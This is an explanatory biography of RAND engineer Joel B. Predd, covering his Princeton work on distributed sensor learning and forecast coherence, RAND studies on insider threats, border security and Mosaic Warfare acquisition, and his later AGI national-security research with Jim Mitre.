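# Joel B. Predd's career from electrical engineering to research on artificial general intelligence at RAND

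## Who is Joel Predd, and what did Predd's engineering training cover?

Joel B. Predd is a senior engineer at RAND, a US nonprofit research organization, and writes about the national security problems that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could bring. In their February 2025 paper, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Predd and Jim Mitre use the term to mean AI with human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks. Predd trained in electrical engineering and published early work on sensor networks and the mathematics of probability forecasts.

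RAND, which is headquartered in Santa Monica, California, does much of its work for government sponsors. It also operates several federally funded research and development centers, which outside organizations run under long-term US government sponsorship. In an undated job notice, RAND reported about 1,770 staff and $346 million in annual revenue, and listed government agencies, international organizations and foundations as sponsors of its research.

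Predd earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from Purdue University in 2001 and a master's degree in the same subject from Princeton in 2003, according to the author biography in *Consistency in Models for Distributed Learning under Communication Constraints*, a January 2006 paper by Predd, Kulkarni and Poor. Predd spent the summer of 2004 with a machine learning group at National ICT Australia in Canberra and the summer of 2005 as a summer associate at RAND. *Students*, a Princeton University page listing Sanjeev Kulkarni's former students, dates Predd's doctorate to 2006 and lists RAND as the next employer. Neither source explains why Predd chose RAND.

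Predd had an address at RAND's Pittsburgh office by October 2007. Reading Length's catalog page *Joel B. Predd* lists RAND reports from 2010 to 2021 on border security, naval shipbuilding and military forces. Predd was executive-technical director of the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment from October 2022 to May 2023, according to the network's page *Joel Predd*. The network's web pages belong to Carnegie Mellon University. The paper with Mitre followed in 2025.

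### Learning from scattered sensors

Kulkarni and H. Vincent Poor, both professors of electrical engineering at Princeton, jointly advised Predd's dissertation, *Topics in Distributed Inference*. The papers the three published in those years deal with distributed learning, which means fitting a statistical model when the data are spread across many devices that can exchange only a little information. The Army Research Office, the Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation and Draper Laboratory funded parts of this research.

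The standard example is a wireless sensor network. Small devices scattered over a city each measure the local temperature, and a central computer, the "fusion center", has to produce a temperature map of the whole area. This would be routine if the fusion center had all the measurements, but sending them by radio uses energy and bandwidth, and the sensors have little of either.

Much of the earlier work on this problem made strong statistical assumptions, for instance that the temperature field follows a Gaussian distribution with a known pattern of dependence. In *Distributed Learning in Wireless Sensor Networks*, Predd, Kulkarni and Poor accepted that some applications justify such assumptions, but wrote that in others prior knowledge is "at best vague", and errors in the model carry over into the results. They therefore chose nonparametric methods, which use the data to determine the form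 of the answer. The drawback is that the guarantees mostly apply as the number of sensors grows without limit. They left the speed of learning with finite data to future work.

Part of this research concerned how little information the sensors can send before learning becomes impossible. In the *Consistency* paper, each sensor holds one training example, an input with its label. The fusion center broadcasts a new input, and each sensor either stays silent or returns one bit. Predd and colleagues studied whether such a network can be universally consistent, meaning that its expected error approaches the lowest achievable error whatever the distribution of the data.

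It can for yes-or-no labels. A sensor sends its own label if the new input lies within a certain radius of its own example and stays silent otherwise, and the fusion center takes the majority. The radius has to shrink toward zero as sensors are added, but slowly enough that the number within range keeps growing. Since silence is in effect a third message, each sensor conveys log₂3, or about 1.58 bits. Classification still works if every sensor must send a label. Sensors out of range then flip a fair coin, and the radius must shrink more slowly so that the informed answers outweigh the guesses.

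Estimating a number, such as a temperature, is harder. If sensors may stay silent, each sensor within range can send the result of a coin flip whose bias encodes its measurement, and the fusion center rescales the average of the replies. This method is consistent under mild conditions on the data. If every sensor must reply, no rule is consistent, at least within the natural but restricted class that the three considered. They proved this by constructing two situations with different true answers in which the fusion center receives statistically identical streams of bits, so it cannot be right in both.

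The other line of research produced a practical algorithm. Predd, Kulkarni and Poor, in *Regression in Sensor Networks*, developed it for sensors in 2005, and the next year extended it to any group of "agents" with partly overlapping data in *Distributed Kernel Regression*. Its starting point is a standard method for data held in one place, which picks the function f that minimizes

Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)² + λ‖f‖²

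Here yⱼ is the measurement at location xⱼ. The first term measures the misfit to the data, the second penalizes complicated functions, and λ sets the balance between them. The designer chooses a kernel, a function K(x, x′) that expresses how similar two inputs are, and this choice determines which functions count as complicated. For temperature, nearby locations would count as similar.

The distributed version gives every sensor i its own function fᵢ and requires agreement only at data points that sensors share. If zⱼ is the agreed value at point j, the task is to minimize

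Σⱼ (zⱼ − yⱼ)² + Σᵢ λᵢ‖fᵢ‖²

subject to fᵢ(xⱼ) = zⱼ at every point j to which sensor i has access. The sensors solve this by taking turns:

1. Each zⱼ starts out equal to the measurement yⱼ, and each fᵢ starts at zero.
2. Sensor i reads the current values zⱼ at its accessible points and refits, minimizing Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − zⱼ)² + λᵢ‖f − fᵢ‖², where fᵢ is its previous estimate.
3. It replaces those zⱼ with its new predictions. The next sensor does the same, and after the last one the cycle begins again.

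Neighbors thus exchange predictions at shared points, which are single numbers, and never the fitted functions themselves.

The proof of convergence is geometric. Each refit is a perpendicular projection onto the set of solutions in which that sensor's function matches the values at its points. With two crossing lines, for example, a path that follows perpendiculars back and forth from one line to the other closes in on the point where they cross. John von Neumann studied the general form of this procedure, and the general result implies that the sensors' estimates converge to the solution of the problem with shared-point constraints as the number of cycles grows.

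That solution need not match what a central computer with all the data would find. Predd and colleagues proved that each final estimate is a weighted sum of kernel functions centered on that agent's own accessible points, so an agent with few points remains limited however many messages it receives. They also showed that every agent arrives at the central estimate, with λ equal to the sum of the λᵢ, if the shared points generate the same space of functions as the agents' full local data, along a chain that links all the agents. For example, suppose the agents are fitting a linear function of d variables, and all of them can see the same d linearly independent examples. An agent with just one further private example still ends up with the regularized linear fit to everybody's data. In tests on simulated sensor data, exchanging messages improved accuracy, and the results were comparable with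 those of the central method.

### The coherence theorem

Predd also worked at Princeton with the psychologist Daniel Osherson, studying the probabilities people give when they make forecasts. A set of forecasts is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.6 is incoherent, because the two should sum to 1. Predd, Osherson and colleagues released *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* as a preprint in October 2007 and published it in a journal in 2009. The paper proves that, for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set would score better whatever happens, if accuracy is measured with a continuous proper scoring rule.

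The forecaster receives a penalty once the outcome is known. Under squared error, the penalty for a forecast p is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they state the probability they believe. Someone who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 from saying 0.6 and 0.2425 from saying 0.65. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule, because the same person could lower the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47 by saying 0.65.

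The theorem covers any finite list of events and any scoring rule that meets two conditions. The honest forecast must be the only one that minimizes the expected penalty, and the penalty must vary continuously with the stated probability. It may be infinite for someone who was certain and wrong. The total penalty is the sum over events. The result then has two directions:

- If a forecast is incoherent, some coherent forecast has a strictly lower penalty in every possible outcome.
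- If a forecast is coherent, no different forecast does at least as well in every possible outcome.

In the rain example, if it rains, the squared-error penalty for forecasts of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it stays dry, the two terms swap and the total is the same. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5 have a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way, so the incoherent forecaster's penalty is 0.02 higher whether or not it rains.

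Plotting the same example, with the forecast for rain on one axis and for no rain on the other, shows the idea of the proof. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts are exactly the points on the line segment between them. The forecast (0.6, 0.6) lies off the segment, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). Under squared error, the penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome that occurs. By Pythagoras, moving to the nearest point reduces the squared distance to each outcome by 0.02, the square of the distance moved.

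With more events, the segment becomes a many-sided solid whose corners are the possible outcomes. For other scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replaced squared distance with a Bregman divergence, a measure of separation built from a suitable convex function. They showed that every rule of the required kind corresponds to such a divergence and that an inequality version of the Pythagorean theorem still holds, which proves the first direction. For the second, suppose a rival forecast does at least as well as a coherent one at every corner. The difference between their divergences changes linearly across the solid, so the rival forecast also does at least as well at every point in the solid, including the coherent forecast itself. The coherent forecast's divergence from itself is zero, and the rival can match that only if the two forecasts are the same.

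The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti had already proved the result for squared error. Dennis Lindley extended it to a broad class of scoring rules in 1982, but his version required transforming the forecasts, which made the result hard to interpret. The 2007 proof needs no transformation. Predd and his coauthors described the theorem as apparently new but closely related to earlier results, and they left open whether it holds for discontinuous scoring rules.

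A coherent forecast can still be bad. Someone who gives 0.99 to rain and 0.01 to no rain is coherent, but on a dry day gets a penalty of about 1.96, nearly four times that of the incoherent forecaster above. The result guarantees only that each incoherent forecast is beaten by some coherent one, which can depend on the scoring rule.

The theorem matters to philosophers because it gives a reason for degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability. The older argument is that a person whose beliefs are incoherent, meaning they break those laws, will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. The theorem shows, without relying on bets, that if a proper scoring rule measures inaccuracy, that person could hold a different set of beliefs that would be closer to the truth however things turn out. Predd and colleagues called this a "partial vindication" of probability. It is partial because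 it assumes that a proper scoring rule is the right measure of inaccuracy.

Later writers have applied the same geometry to disagreement. In *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, Pettigrew (2017) imagines two influenza experts asked whether the next pandemic will come in 2019. One gives 0.5 to yes and 0.1 to no, and the other gives 0.2 and 0.6. One could correct each expert's probabilities and then average them, or average them first and then correct the result. With squared error, both methods give 0.5 and 0.5 here. Pettigrew asks when such procedures agree in general.

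In *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) name the theorem after Predd and co-authors and use the guaranteed saving to measure incoherence. With squared error, the rain forecasts would score 0.02. They apply the idea to merging expert forecasts and to language models, whose stated opinions can shift with small changes of wording. An existing technique trains a simple classifier, called a "probe", to read a model's belief from its internal state, partly by requiring the probabilities of a claim and its negation to sum to 1. Hess and Levine propose extending this requirement to many logically related claims, because they think anything that counts as a belief should roughly obey the laws of probability.

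### Combining forecasts from imperfect experts

The theorem also implies that correcting incoherent forecasts can only help. In *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2008) used this result to develop a method for decision makers who consult panels of experts. The usual approach, averaging the experts' probabilities, works if every expert is coherent and answers every question, but real experts often give incoherent forecasts and skip questions.

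When experts skip questions, averaging their answers can produce incoherent forecasts, even if each expert is coherent. For example, Alice gives event p a probability of 0.75 and event q 0.20. Bob gives p 0.60 and "p and q" 0.40. Chris gives zero to both q and "p and q". The available answers average 0.675 for p, 0.10 for q and 0.20 for "p and q", which makes "p and q" more likely than q. Osherson and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi had earlier proposed a remedy, which they called the "coherent approximation principle". They proposed finding the coherent forecasts with the smallest total squared difference from the experts' answers. Here that leaves p at 0.675 and moves both q and "p and q" to 0.15.

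For large panels, the exact calculation is infeasible because the number of quantities to track doubles with every additional basic event. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, a 2006 conference paper by Predd, Kulkarni and the same two colleagues, solves this problem with the method the four had used for sensors. The algorithm splits the forecasts into small overlapping groups, such as the forecasts for p, q, and "p and q". It makes one group coherent with the smallest possible change, passes the corrected numbers on to the next group, and cycles through the groups until the numbers settle. The final forecasts are coherent within each group but not necessarily as a whole. The squared-error penalty never rises from one cycle to the next, whatever the outcome.

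They tested the algorithm on five existing data sets, in which a total of 160 people each judged 34 events (10 simple and 24 compound). The figures below are Brier scores, which measure average squared error, so lower is better.

| Forecasters and topic | People | Original forecasts | Each person corrected separately | Simple average | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice University MBA students, stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
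| Rice students, economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball fans, first Houston Rockets game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball fans, second Rockets game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston homeowners, property and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

The new method has the lowest penalty every time, but its lead over simple averaging ranges from about 14 percent on stocks to under 3 percent on the second basketball game. Some improvement on the original forecasts was mathematically guaranteed, so only its size is informative. A second measure, which carries no such guarantee, gave more mixed results. It is the average probability assigned to events that happened minus the average for events that did not. On this measure, correcting each person separately did better than combining the panel in four of the five data sets.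 The gain in speed is clearer. The algorithm processed the 1,598 stock forecasts in about 10 seconds on a desktop processor of the time, while Osherson and Vardi's earlier program took hours.

Osherson, Kulkarni and Poor later extended the approach without Predd. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), written with Guanchun Wang, they gave more weight to judges who seemed more credible and applied the method to nearly half a million estimates that some 16,000 people had made about the 2008 US presidential election.

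Pettigrew found a weakness in how the underlying principle treats skipped questions. In an example from the blog post *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017), exactly one of three things must happen. Amira gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Benito gives the first two 0.2 and 0.6 and skips the third, though these answers already commit Benito to 0.2 for it. The combined forecast is 0.25, 0.6 and 0.15 if Benito states that third probability, but 0.2625, 0.6125 and 0.125 if Benito leaves it out. The second result is closer to Amira's forecast because Amira has answered more questions. Weighting each expert by the number of answers does not remove the discrepancy. Pettigrew proposes replacing each expert's partial answers with the full set of coherent forecasts compatible with them, then finding the forecast closest to all of those sets.

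## What did Predd work on at RAND before AGI?

Predd joined RAND after finishing a doctorate in 2006 and was publishing on computer security by 2008. Later work covered border patrols, Navy combat systems and land-based missiles. By 2020 Predd was running a RAND research center on defense technology and purchasing. The best-documented work from these years is a game about how the US Department of Defense might buy a new kind of military force.

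### Insiders and passwords

In 2008, Predd published *Insiders Behaving Badly* with Jeffrey Hunker, Carla Bulford and Shari Lawrence Pfleeger, an information scientist at RAND. The article is about "insider threats", people with legitimate access whose behavior puts an organization's data or systems at risk. Most computer security instead tries to keep intruders out. The article came out of a project that the Department of Homeland Security funded through an institute at Dartmouth College.

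The project's researchers soon found that people meant different things by "insider" and by "threat", as Pfleeger and Stolfo (2009), in *Guest Editors' Introduction*, recalled. An insider could be an employee, but also an auditor, a business partner or even another computer system. Predd and coauthors did not impose one definition. They offered a common vocabulary instead, which describes any incident by four elements:

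- the organization, with the policy it has stated
- the computer system, with the policy built into it
- the individual, who has some idea of the policy and some intention
- the environment of laws, economics and ethics.

Policy appears three times because the versions often differ. Most organizations forbid personal use of their computers but ignore much of it. Practice can also be stricter than the written rule, as when a guard challenges a worker with a valid badge for being in the office at 2 a.m.

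Sorting incidents this way is meant to help in choosing a sensible response. Someone who clicks the wrong menu entry and a former employee seeking revenge may do similar damage, but punishment makes sense only for the former employee. Pfleeger and Stolfo worked through a case in which the person means no harm and neither the written rules nor the software covers the act. Their suggestions included writing a policy, building it into the system and training users.

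Two years later, a longer article, *Insiders Behaving Badly* (Pfleeger, Predd and colleagues, 2010), applied the framework to four real incidents: the removal of a hard drive, a theft of intellectual property, a tax fraud and a flood of e-mail replies. Four cases can show that the vocabulary fits quite different events, but not that organizations using it suffer less harm. In 2009 the data to test that hardly existed, because companies hid incidents to protect their reputations and most surveys polled whoever was willing to answer. One carefully sampled government survey, covering 7,818 businesses, attributed 40 percent of incidents to insiders.

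Between these two articles, Predd and Parker (2009) wrote *Toward a Cognitive Analysis of Insider Threats*, which used behavioral decision theory, the study of how people actually make choices, to form hypotheses about how users pick passwords. From these they derived ways to help people choose passwords that are memorable and secure. They proposed experiments to test the hypotheses and the methods, but reported none. RAND issued the study as a working paper, a format meant to invite comments before formal review, so its ideas about passwords remain conjectures.

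### Borders, ships and missiles

Two reports for border officials came next. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Border Security Between Ports-of-Entry* (Willis, Predd and colleagues, 2010) recommended ways to measure how well the United States intercepts and deters illegal crossings, and how well it uses shared intelligence. *Using Pattern Analysis and Systematic Randomness to Allocate U.S. Border Security Resources* (Predd, Willis and colleagues, 2012) examined where to send patrols. An agency can study past crossings and patrol the busiest places, but smugglers notice and move. It can also patrol at random, which is harder to predict but ignores what the agency knows. The team simulated agents and smugglers in thousands of scenarios, varying the number of patrols, the flow of smugglers and the length of the border. They found that combining the two techniques raised the share of smugglers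 caught. The result depends on how the simulated smugglers learn, and real ones may learn differently.

DeLuca, Predd and colleagues studied the Aegis combat system, then operating on 84 ships, for the US Navy in *Assessing Aegis Program Transition to an Open-Architecture Model* (2013). The Navy wanted to replace custom-built components with commercial processors and a shared library of software. The team recommended giving every ship new software and new hardware every four years, with the two upgrades offset by two years. They also warned that people invested in the old process might resist the change, a problem that came up again in the work on Mosaic Warfare.

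After a 2015 report on Australian naval shipbuilding, Predd turned to land forces. In *What Role Can Land-Based, Multi-Domain Anti-Access/Area Denial Forces Play ...*, Bonds, Predd and colleagues (2017) considered ground-based weapons that keep an enemy's ships and aircraft out of an area. They focused mainly on China and Russia, and judged such weapons an affordable way for US allies to deter or defeat attacks.

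This list is probably incomplete. A biography from April 2020 mentions recent projects on long-term trends in US power projection and on land-based firepower, but names no reports. The public summaries credit whole teams, so Predd's own share of each study is unknown. The biography also lists Predd as director of RAND's Acquisition and Technology Policy Center, overseeing research for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and foreign sponsors. It gives no date for the appointment.

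### Games as evidence

The biography accompanies a paper on method, *Building a Broader Base for Evidence-Based Acquisition Policy-making* (Bartels, Drezner and Predd, 2020). "Acquisition" is the Pentagon's word for deciding what equipment it needs, paying for it, developing it and buying it. Pentagon leaders wanted data to guide changes in acquisition rules. Bartels, Drezner and Predd agreed that data could do this, but only for small changes. Good historical data covered perhaps 300 of the largest programs. Managers came and went during each program, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a rule from the effect of a new manager. No historical data exist for a really new rule.

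Experts can judge a new rule without data, but often cannot explain how they reached their view. A policy game puts them in official roles and has them make specific decisions through a defined process. The organizers project the consequences, and the players must respond. Researchers can watch the players disagree and ask them why. Bartels and colleagues cautioned that a game is a model, and that it suits large changes better than minor ones or precise estimates.

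They had tried the method on "middle-tier" acquisition, a faster route for equipment that should be ready within five years. Nine RAND experts spent a day on seven fictional programs. They placed chips on a board to vote for a route and mark the risks. For each program that took the new route, the staff combined its risks with the experts' plan into a range of possible outcomes, then picked one at random.

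The players assigned five programs to the new route, and sometimes chose it for large programs they expected to take longer than five years. Demand from commanders, or the signal a program would send, could outweigh the official criterion. The route had already existed for nearly two years, and the team acknowledged that people who knew it well might find such observations familiar, but argued that the game had produced them in one day. That speed counts in the method's favor, but quickly finding problems that people already know about is easier than foreseeing new ones.

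### A force made of tiles

The next game concerned a much larger change, a concept called Mosaic Warfare developed by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military technology. An article in War on the Rocks explains the name by comparing today's forces to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece fits only its neighbor, whereas mosaic tiles can go together in many ways. DARPA asked RAND whether the Pentagon could buy such a force, and Predd, Schmid and colleagues (2021) used a policy game to study the question in *Acquiring a Mosaic Force*.

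In a later conference paper on the same project, Predd, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *Resourcing a Mosaic Force*, defined the concept by three properties:

- **Fractionation** is the degree to which a force spreads its functions over many platforms. An F-35 fighter is the opposite case, since one aircraft carries sensors, weapons, communications and jamming equipment.
- **Heterogeneity** is the degree to which platforms differ in what they can do. In a heterogeneous force, a drone, a balloon and a cheap cruise missile might all be able to jam the same radar.
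- **Composability** is the degree to which commanders can combine the elements in new ways. Ballistic missile defense, with its fixed chain from sensor to interceptor, has little of it. A Mosaic commander would assemble the chain at the time of the mission, with an AI-enabled decision aid.

DARPA expected such a force to confuse an enemy and be quicker to build. Simple elements carry less risk than a fighter that must do everything, and they can be expendable, which saves on repairs and upgrades. RAND took the military and technical advantages as given. It hypothesized that simpler equipment might be necessary for much faster fielding but would not be enough without new ways of setting requirements and allocating money.

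The team ran the game three times, twice internally while the design was still changing and once as a "capstone" with players from DARPA and RAND. Each run took three half-day online sessions. The players included former Pentagon officials, whom the team gave roles close to their old jobs. *Posturing DoD for Mosaic Warfare* (Predd, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) set the game's purchasing decisions in 2028 to 2032, in preparation for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2035. The mission was to attack enemy ships.

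The first session dealt with the existing acquisition system. Players read short stories in which the Pentagon bought a Mosaic element, then listed what would have to be true of today's rules for each story to happen. In the second and third sessions, they worked under an alternative system the RAND team had designed.

### One sensor, one year

In one of the stories, a small firm demonstrates a new sensor for detecting electronic signals. Analysts estimate an 80 percent chance that the sensor, mounted on a drone or a tethered balloon, would make the mission 20 percent more effective in a fifth of the scenarios they study. The sensor also outperforms every similar one in service or development. The Pentagon decides to fit it to balloons already in service and signs a contract with the firm. The balloon contractor installs the first sensors in time for an exercise in the Pacific, at an unplanned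 cost equal to 5 percent of the balloon program's yearly budget. The sensors then help land-based weapons find their targets in a live-fire test.

All of this happens within one year, which the Pentagon's budget process makes difficult. Under this annual process, called Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE), managers have to request funds roughly two years before they can spend them. To have money ready for the sensor, someone would have had to request it about two years before the firm showed that it worked.

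The alternative is to move money from something else, which officials call reprogramming. In 2022 Predd and colleagues gave the limits on what the executive in charge of a group of programs could move without asking Congress:

| Type of money | Limit, whichever is lower |
|---|---|
| Research, development and testing | 20 percent of the program's cost in this category, or $10 million |
| Procurement | 20 percent of the program's cost in this category, or $20 million |

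Suppose the balloon program spends $100 million a year, all on procurement, and the limit is based on that amount. Installing the sensors would cost $5 million, well below the $20 million ceiling, but four such upgrades in a year would reach it. In a $500 million program, a single 5 percent upgrade would cost $25 million and exceed the ceiling.

So one sensor might get through, and the players likewise thought the existing process could handle a few such purchases but not the number a Mosaic force would need. Larger transfers require congressional approval, which takes time and uses up political goodwill. The players thought no single cheap sensor was worth that effort. A series of small requests would obscure the value of the whole force.

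The delay causes other problems. A startup may not be able to wait two years for its first payment. A program may also have to use a component that managers chose years earlier, even when a better one is available by the time of assembly. In another story, US intelligence discovers a new Chinese surveillance drone and the Air Force revives an old jamming device to counter it, which also requires money nobody had planned for.

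Predd and colleagues found nothing in the rules that prevents the Pentagon from buying simple, varied and combinable equipment for a Mosaic force. The Pentagon already has ways to speed up individual purchases, but these are mostly exceptions to the standard process, and the Mosaic concept depends on speeding up purchases routinely.

### The Joint Mission Office

The alternative system centered on a hypothetical Joint Mission Office that would report to the secretary of defense. The office would take over much of the authority to set requirements, allocate money and buy equipment, but only for sensors, munitions, expendable drones and other supporting equipment for attacking ships in the Indo-Pacific. The military services would keep responsibility for major ships and aircraft.

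Each year the office would publish a ranked list of needs and review the services' spending on the mission. It would award its own funds by competition, maintain a pool of pre-approved vendors and run a dedicated test range. Congress would let it move its money freely. As a safeguard, the services, the regional command and the office would each have a veto over putting new equipment into use.

Under these rules, the sensor would not need a budget request made two years earlier. The office could pay for it from flexible funds, hire the firm through the vendor pool and test the sensor on its own range. The services and the command would still have to agree before any unit received it.

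In the second session, players divided a budget among invented programs, deciding which to fund fully, which to "keep warm" for later and which to end. The RAND team then projected the results a year ahead. The third session dealt with decisions on individual elements. Central authority made divisive decisions possible, and the vetoes gave players a reason to settle their differences. According to Predd and colleagues, the players representing the services came to see the new office as a source of funding.

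The office left other problems unsolved and created some of its own. Units can absorb only so much new equipment, because each item affects training, maintenance and planning. A force that can combine in countless ways is also hard to test, because it has no obvious standard configuration. Ten small programs might add up to a large one without getting the closer scrutiny a large one normally would. Players also warned that the services might fight back.

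The team compared the office with less drastic options, such as using the middle-tier route or creating an office that only funds the services' own projects. These would be easier to introduce but would solve less. Predd and colleagues expected no option to be best in every respect.

### How much three runs can show

The evidence for the Joint Mission Office is limited. Only the capstone included players from outside RAND, and some of them came from the DARPA office that conceived Mosaic Warfare and funded the study. Players discussed the current system by looking for its faults, then made decisions under the alternative, so the game does not directly compare how the two perform.

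The designers' omissions matter at least as much. They assumed that all the equipment would work together and that the Pentagon had already embraced the concept. Nobody played Congress or industry, even though the office's main advantage was money that Congress would have to release from its usual controls. Players remarked that Congress has limited patience. The agreement between the office and the services is also weak evidence of how real services would act, because their officials would have budgets and careers at stake.

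The findings about PPBE are better supported, mainly because they do not depend on the game. The two-year delay and the transfer limits are part of the written process, and many people had already complained about them. Predd and colleagues called their findings "not necessarily novel" and presented the game as a new source of evidence for them. The players were experienced officials who presumably knew the complaints, so their agreement adds only a little. The game was more useful for studying the alternative system, since no one had experience with it. It turned up objections that a designer could miss, such as the strain on units receiving the equipment, but it could not measure how much time the office would save. The team recommended more games and a simulation of the whole flow of projects to find the bottlenecks.

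### The technology assessment network

In October 2022 Predd became Executive-Technical Director of the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment (NNCTA), a group of mostly academic researchers led by Carnegie Mellon professor Erica Fuchs. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had required the National Science Foundation to identify technologies that could help with major national problems. The foundation gave the network $4 million for a one-year pilot, according to the *Introduction* to NNCTA's final report. The network was to show how data and analysis could already help identify such technologies, what gaps remained, and what kind of organization could fill them.

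NNCTA's members tried out methods in five areas: global competitiveness, artificial intelligence, semiconductors, biopharmaceuticals, and energy and critical materials. *Securing America's Future* reported that China had the world's highest share of "disruptive" scientific papers, meaning papers that start a new line of research. This contradicted a common belief that China led only in quantity, though the network called the measures initial and wanted experts in each field to check them. It also found that companies further ahead in adopting AI were growing in revenue and employment, but the gains were concentrated in large firms and a few regions.

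The main recommendation was a permanent federal program for rapid technology assessment. Like DARPA, it would hire program managers for limited terms and let them choose problems and researchers. The pilot gave some support for this arrangement by producing results in a year, but it did not compare the arrangement with any other. The pilot's members could also expect to benefit from new funding for such research.

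Predd left in May 2023, before the network released the report on October 24. In a note in the report, Fuchs thanks Predd for the first eight months. The network planned first results after six months and a combined analysis after nine, so Predd probably left between the two. The report names other people as leaders of the AI study.

The available sources don't show whether Predd was on leave from RAND while in this post, held both positions or had left RAND for a time. NNCTA's *Contributors* lists an employer for most members of the network but only a title and dates for Predd, and NNCTA's online directory lists a Carnegie Mellon telephone number and e-mail address for him. RAND took part in the network's discussions on semiconductors, and its president, Jason Matheny, reviewed the report, but neither fact clarifies Predd's status at RAND.

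## How did Predd come to write about AGI with Jim Mitre?

RAND launched its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023, seven months after Predd left the technology assessment network. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd describe a group of technologists, strategists, diplomats, economists, philosophers and others working on how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI. They do not say what part Predd had in the launch. The first firm evidence of his work on the subject is his February 2025 paper with Mitre.

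According to a biography for a Harvard event that May, in the Berkman Klein Center's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Predd directed the Acquisition and Technology Policy Center from 2018 until early 2022 and had served at RAND "in various roles since 2006". That wording suggests that Predd kept a tie to RAND during the months with the network, though the biography does not mention the network post. It lists Predd's research interests in 2025 as the geopolitics of AI and the overlap between security and economic competition with China.

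Predd's responsibilities grew with the initiative. In September 2025, it was still part of RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, and Predd was one of five editors of the series that published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). *Infinite Potential*, a report on policy games that Predd wrote with Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), came out on October 22 and already refers to a center for the geopolitics of AGI. RAND's page on its Global and Emerging Risks division now lists Predd as director of the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI but gives no start date.

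These biographies and announcements don't explain why Predd took up AGI. They give only RAND's reason, which is that officials need help preparing for the possibility of AGI. Predd's earlier work may have led naturally to the AGI research, since Predd had studied how the Pentagon buys new technology and then helped run a national network that assessed it. But that is an inference from dates and job titles, which are equally consistent with a manager assigning Predd to the work.

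### Jim Mitre

Mitre came to AGI from defense policy. Mitre trained as a lawyer, helped found the SITE Institute, a private counterterrorism research organization, and then spent more than a decade at the Department of Defense. Mitre's jobs there included executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which sets the department's priorities, and senior advisor on data and AI to the deputy secretary. Between government jobs, Mitre was chief strategy officer at Govini, a data analytics firm.

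At RAND, Mitre directed the International Security and Defense Policy Program and then became the first head of Global and Emerging Risks, the division that now contains Predd's center. On January 12, 2026, RAND promoted him to senior vice president and chief research officer, responsible for all its US-based research (RAND, 2026). Matan Chorev, the division's deputy director, who had written an essay on AI crises with Predd, took over the division in March (RAND, *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director*, 2026).

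The biographies do not describe how Predd and Mitre began working together. They may have known each other through RAND's National Security Research Division, which included both the security program Mitre ran and the acquisition center Predd ran.

### The five problems

A month after the paper appeared, Mitre presented its argument to a Senate subcommittee. The written testimony, Mitre (2025), *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, has the same title as the paper and draws on it. It opens with a scenario in which an AI company announces that its next model can do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. Mitre asked what the government would do. He used the example to show how quickly the balance between attack and defense in computer networks might change, and then set out five separate problems.

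The first is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" that gives a decisive advantage to whoever has it first. Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's computer defenses that a single attack disables the enemy's ability to strike back. Deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation, so a country that could remove that threat would have much less to fear from attacking. In a June 2025 talk, summarized in SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre gave a second example, a tool that accurately predicts how complex situations will turn out. No such tools existed at the time.

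Power could also shift more slowly, as armies and economies adopt the technology. Here Mitre relied on the political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose history of military innovation suggests that adopting a new technology well matters more than inventing it. AGI might shift the advantage between forces that search and forces that hide, between large numbers of weapons and precise ones, or between central and local command. For example, if AI made it easy to pick out submarines in sensor data, a country's heavy investment in submarines would lose much of its value even if no new weapon appeared.

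These two problems call for different policies. If wonder weapons are the main danger, a lead of a few months could be decisive. If Horowitz's pattern holds, that lead matters little, and a government would do better to focus on training, procurement and organization. Mitre did not say which is more likely.

The third problem is that AGI could help people without the necessary expertise build weapons of mass destruction. Much of the relevant information is already public, but a novice may not know which steps matter or how they fit together. An AGI could act as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step in context, for example in writing destructive malware. Mitre acknowledged that knowing how to build such a weapon is different from building it. But building one is also getting easier, partly because AI agents can carry out some of the tasks themselves.

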